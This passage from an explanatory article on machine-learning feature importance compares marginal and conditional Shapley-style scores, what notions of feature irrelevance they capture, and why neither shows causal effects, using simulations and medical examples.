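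These definitions can give different results for the same model. In the running example, the function does not depend on X2, so X2 is irrelevant in the first sense. But X2 has a correlation of 0.8 with the predictions. If X2 were a protected attribute, the model would satisfy a rule against using it but fail demographic parity, a fairness criterion that requires predictions to be independent of the attribute.

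Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't benchmark two methods against each other unless both are designed for the same notion of irrelevance. The loan test shows what can go wrong, because it used one of the two things being compared as the standard for the comparison.

The sensor case favours the second view. The figures of 2 and 0.36 are both correct for the same hospital, model and population because they describe different events. "Unknown" can mean that someone knows a reading is missing, or that the program accepts a false reading as real. The figures no longer conflict once the analyst specifies which meaning applies.

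When an analyst uses one version to estimate the other, any difference between the two is an error. Covert and colleagues, for example, used marginal sampling to approximate conditional SAGE. An analyst who does this can't defend the error by saying that the marginal version answers a different question, because the aim was to estimate the conditional version.

A conditional score depends on the model as well as the population, so the slogan "true to the data" can mislead. For a poor model, the score can be far from what the feature is worth to an optimal one. Some recent work uses the phrase even more loosely. In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) estimate attributions from a model's inputs and predictions, without access to the model. They argue that only attributions "true to the data" make sense in this setting, because models with identical predictions can have different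 Shapley values.

That is a problem only for the marginal version, because models that agree on every real case have the same conditional scores. Fonseca and Stoyanovich estimate the average attribution across the kinds of models and data in their training set, which is neither version as Chen and colleagues defined them. It is therefore safer to state how a score fills in missing values than to rely on a slogan.

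### Neither version shows what causes the outcome

Raskutti and colleagues define a feature as causally irrelevant if setting it to different values would not change the distribution of the outcome. Neither version of importance measures this. The causal argument for the marginal version is about the effect of the program's inputs on its predictions, not the effect of real features on the outcome.

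A second simulation by König and colleagues shows how a feature with no effect on the outcome can look important. A hidden variable C influences X2, X3 and the outcome. X1 and X2 also influence the outcome, but X3 doesn't. The fitted model still gives X3 a weight of 0.67, because X3 carries information about C. If we average predictions before computing the loss, the leave-one-out importance of X3 is 0.33 under the conditional version and 0.56 under the marginal version. When König and colleagues drew replacement values for X3 given C, its score fell to zero, which showed that its importance came entirely from C. This check requires measurements of C.

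A feature can also affect the outcome and still have zero importance. In the paper's first simulation, raising X1 by one unit would raise the outcome by two units on average, one through X3 and one through X4. But the leave-one-out importance of X1 is zero in both versions, because the model already has X3 and X4.

The conditional ranking did recover causes in the gene test, but Chen and colleagues had built the outcome from the genes, so no hidden variable could influence both the genes and the outcome. In real patients, a gene's activity and the response to a drug might both depend on the subtype of the disease, and the gene would then score well without affecting the response.

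In the model of mortality, higher blood pressure and a larger waist lowered the predicted risk of death, possibly because serious illness reduces both. The model could be accurate, and both features important to its accuracy, even if raising people's blood pressure did them no good. Ewald and colleagues make the same point about a doctor who wants to treat a disease rather than predict it. Symptoms may predict the disease very well, but treating them doesn't cure it. Finding out what would cure it requires experiments or knowledge of how the variables affect one another.
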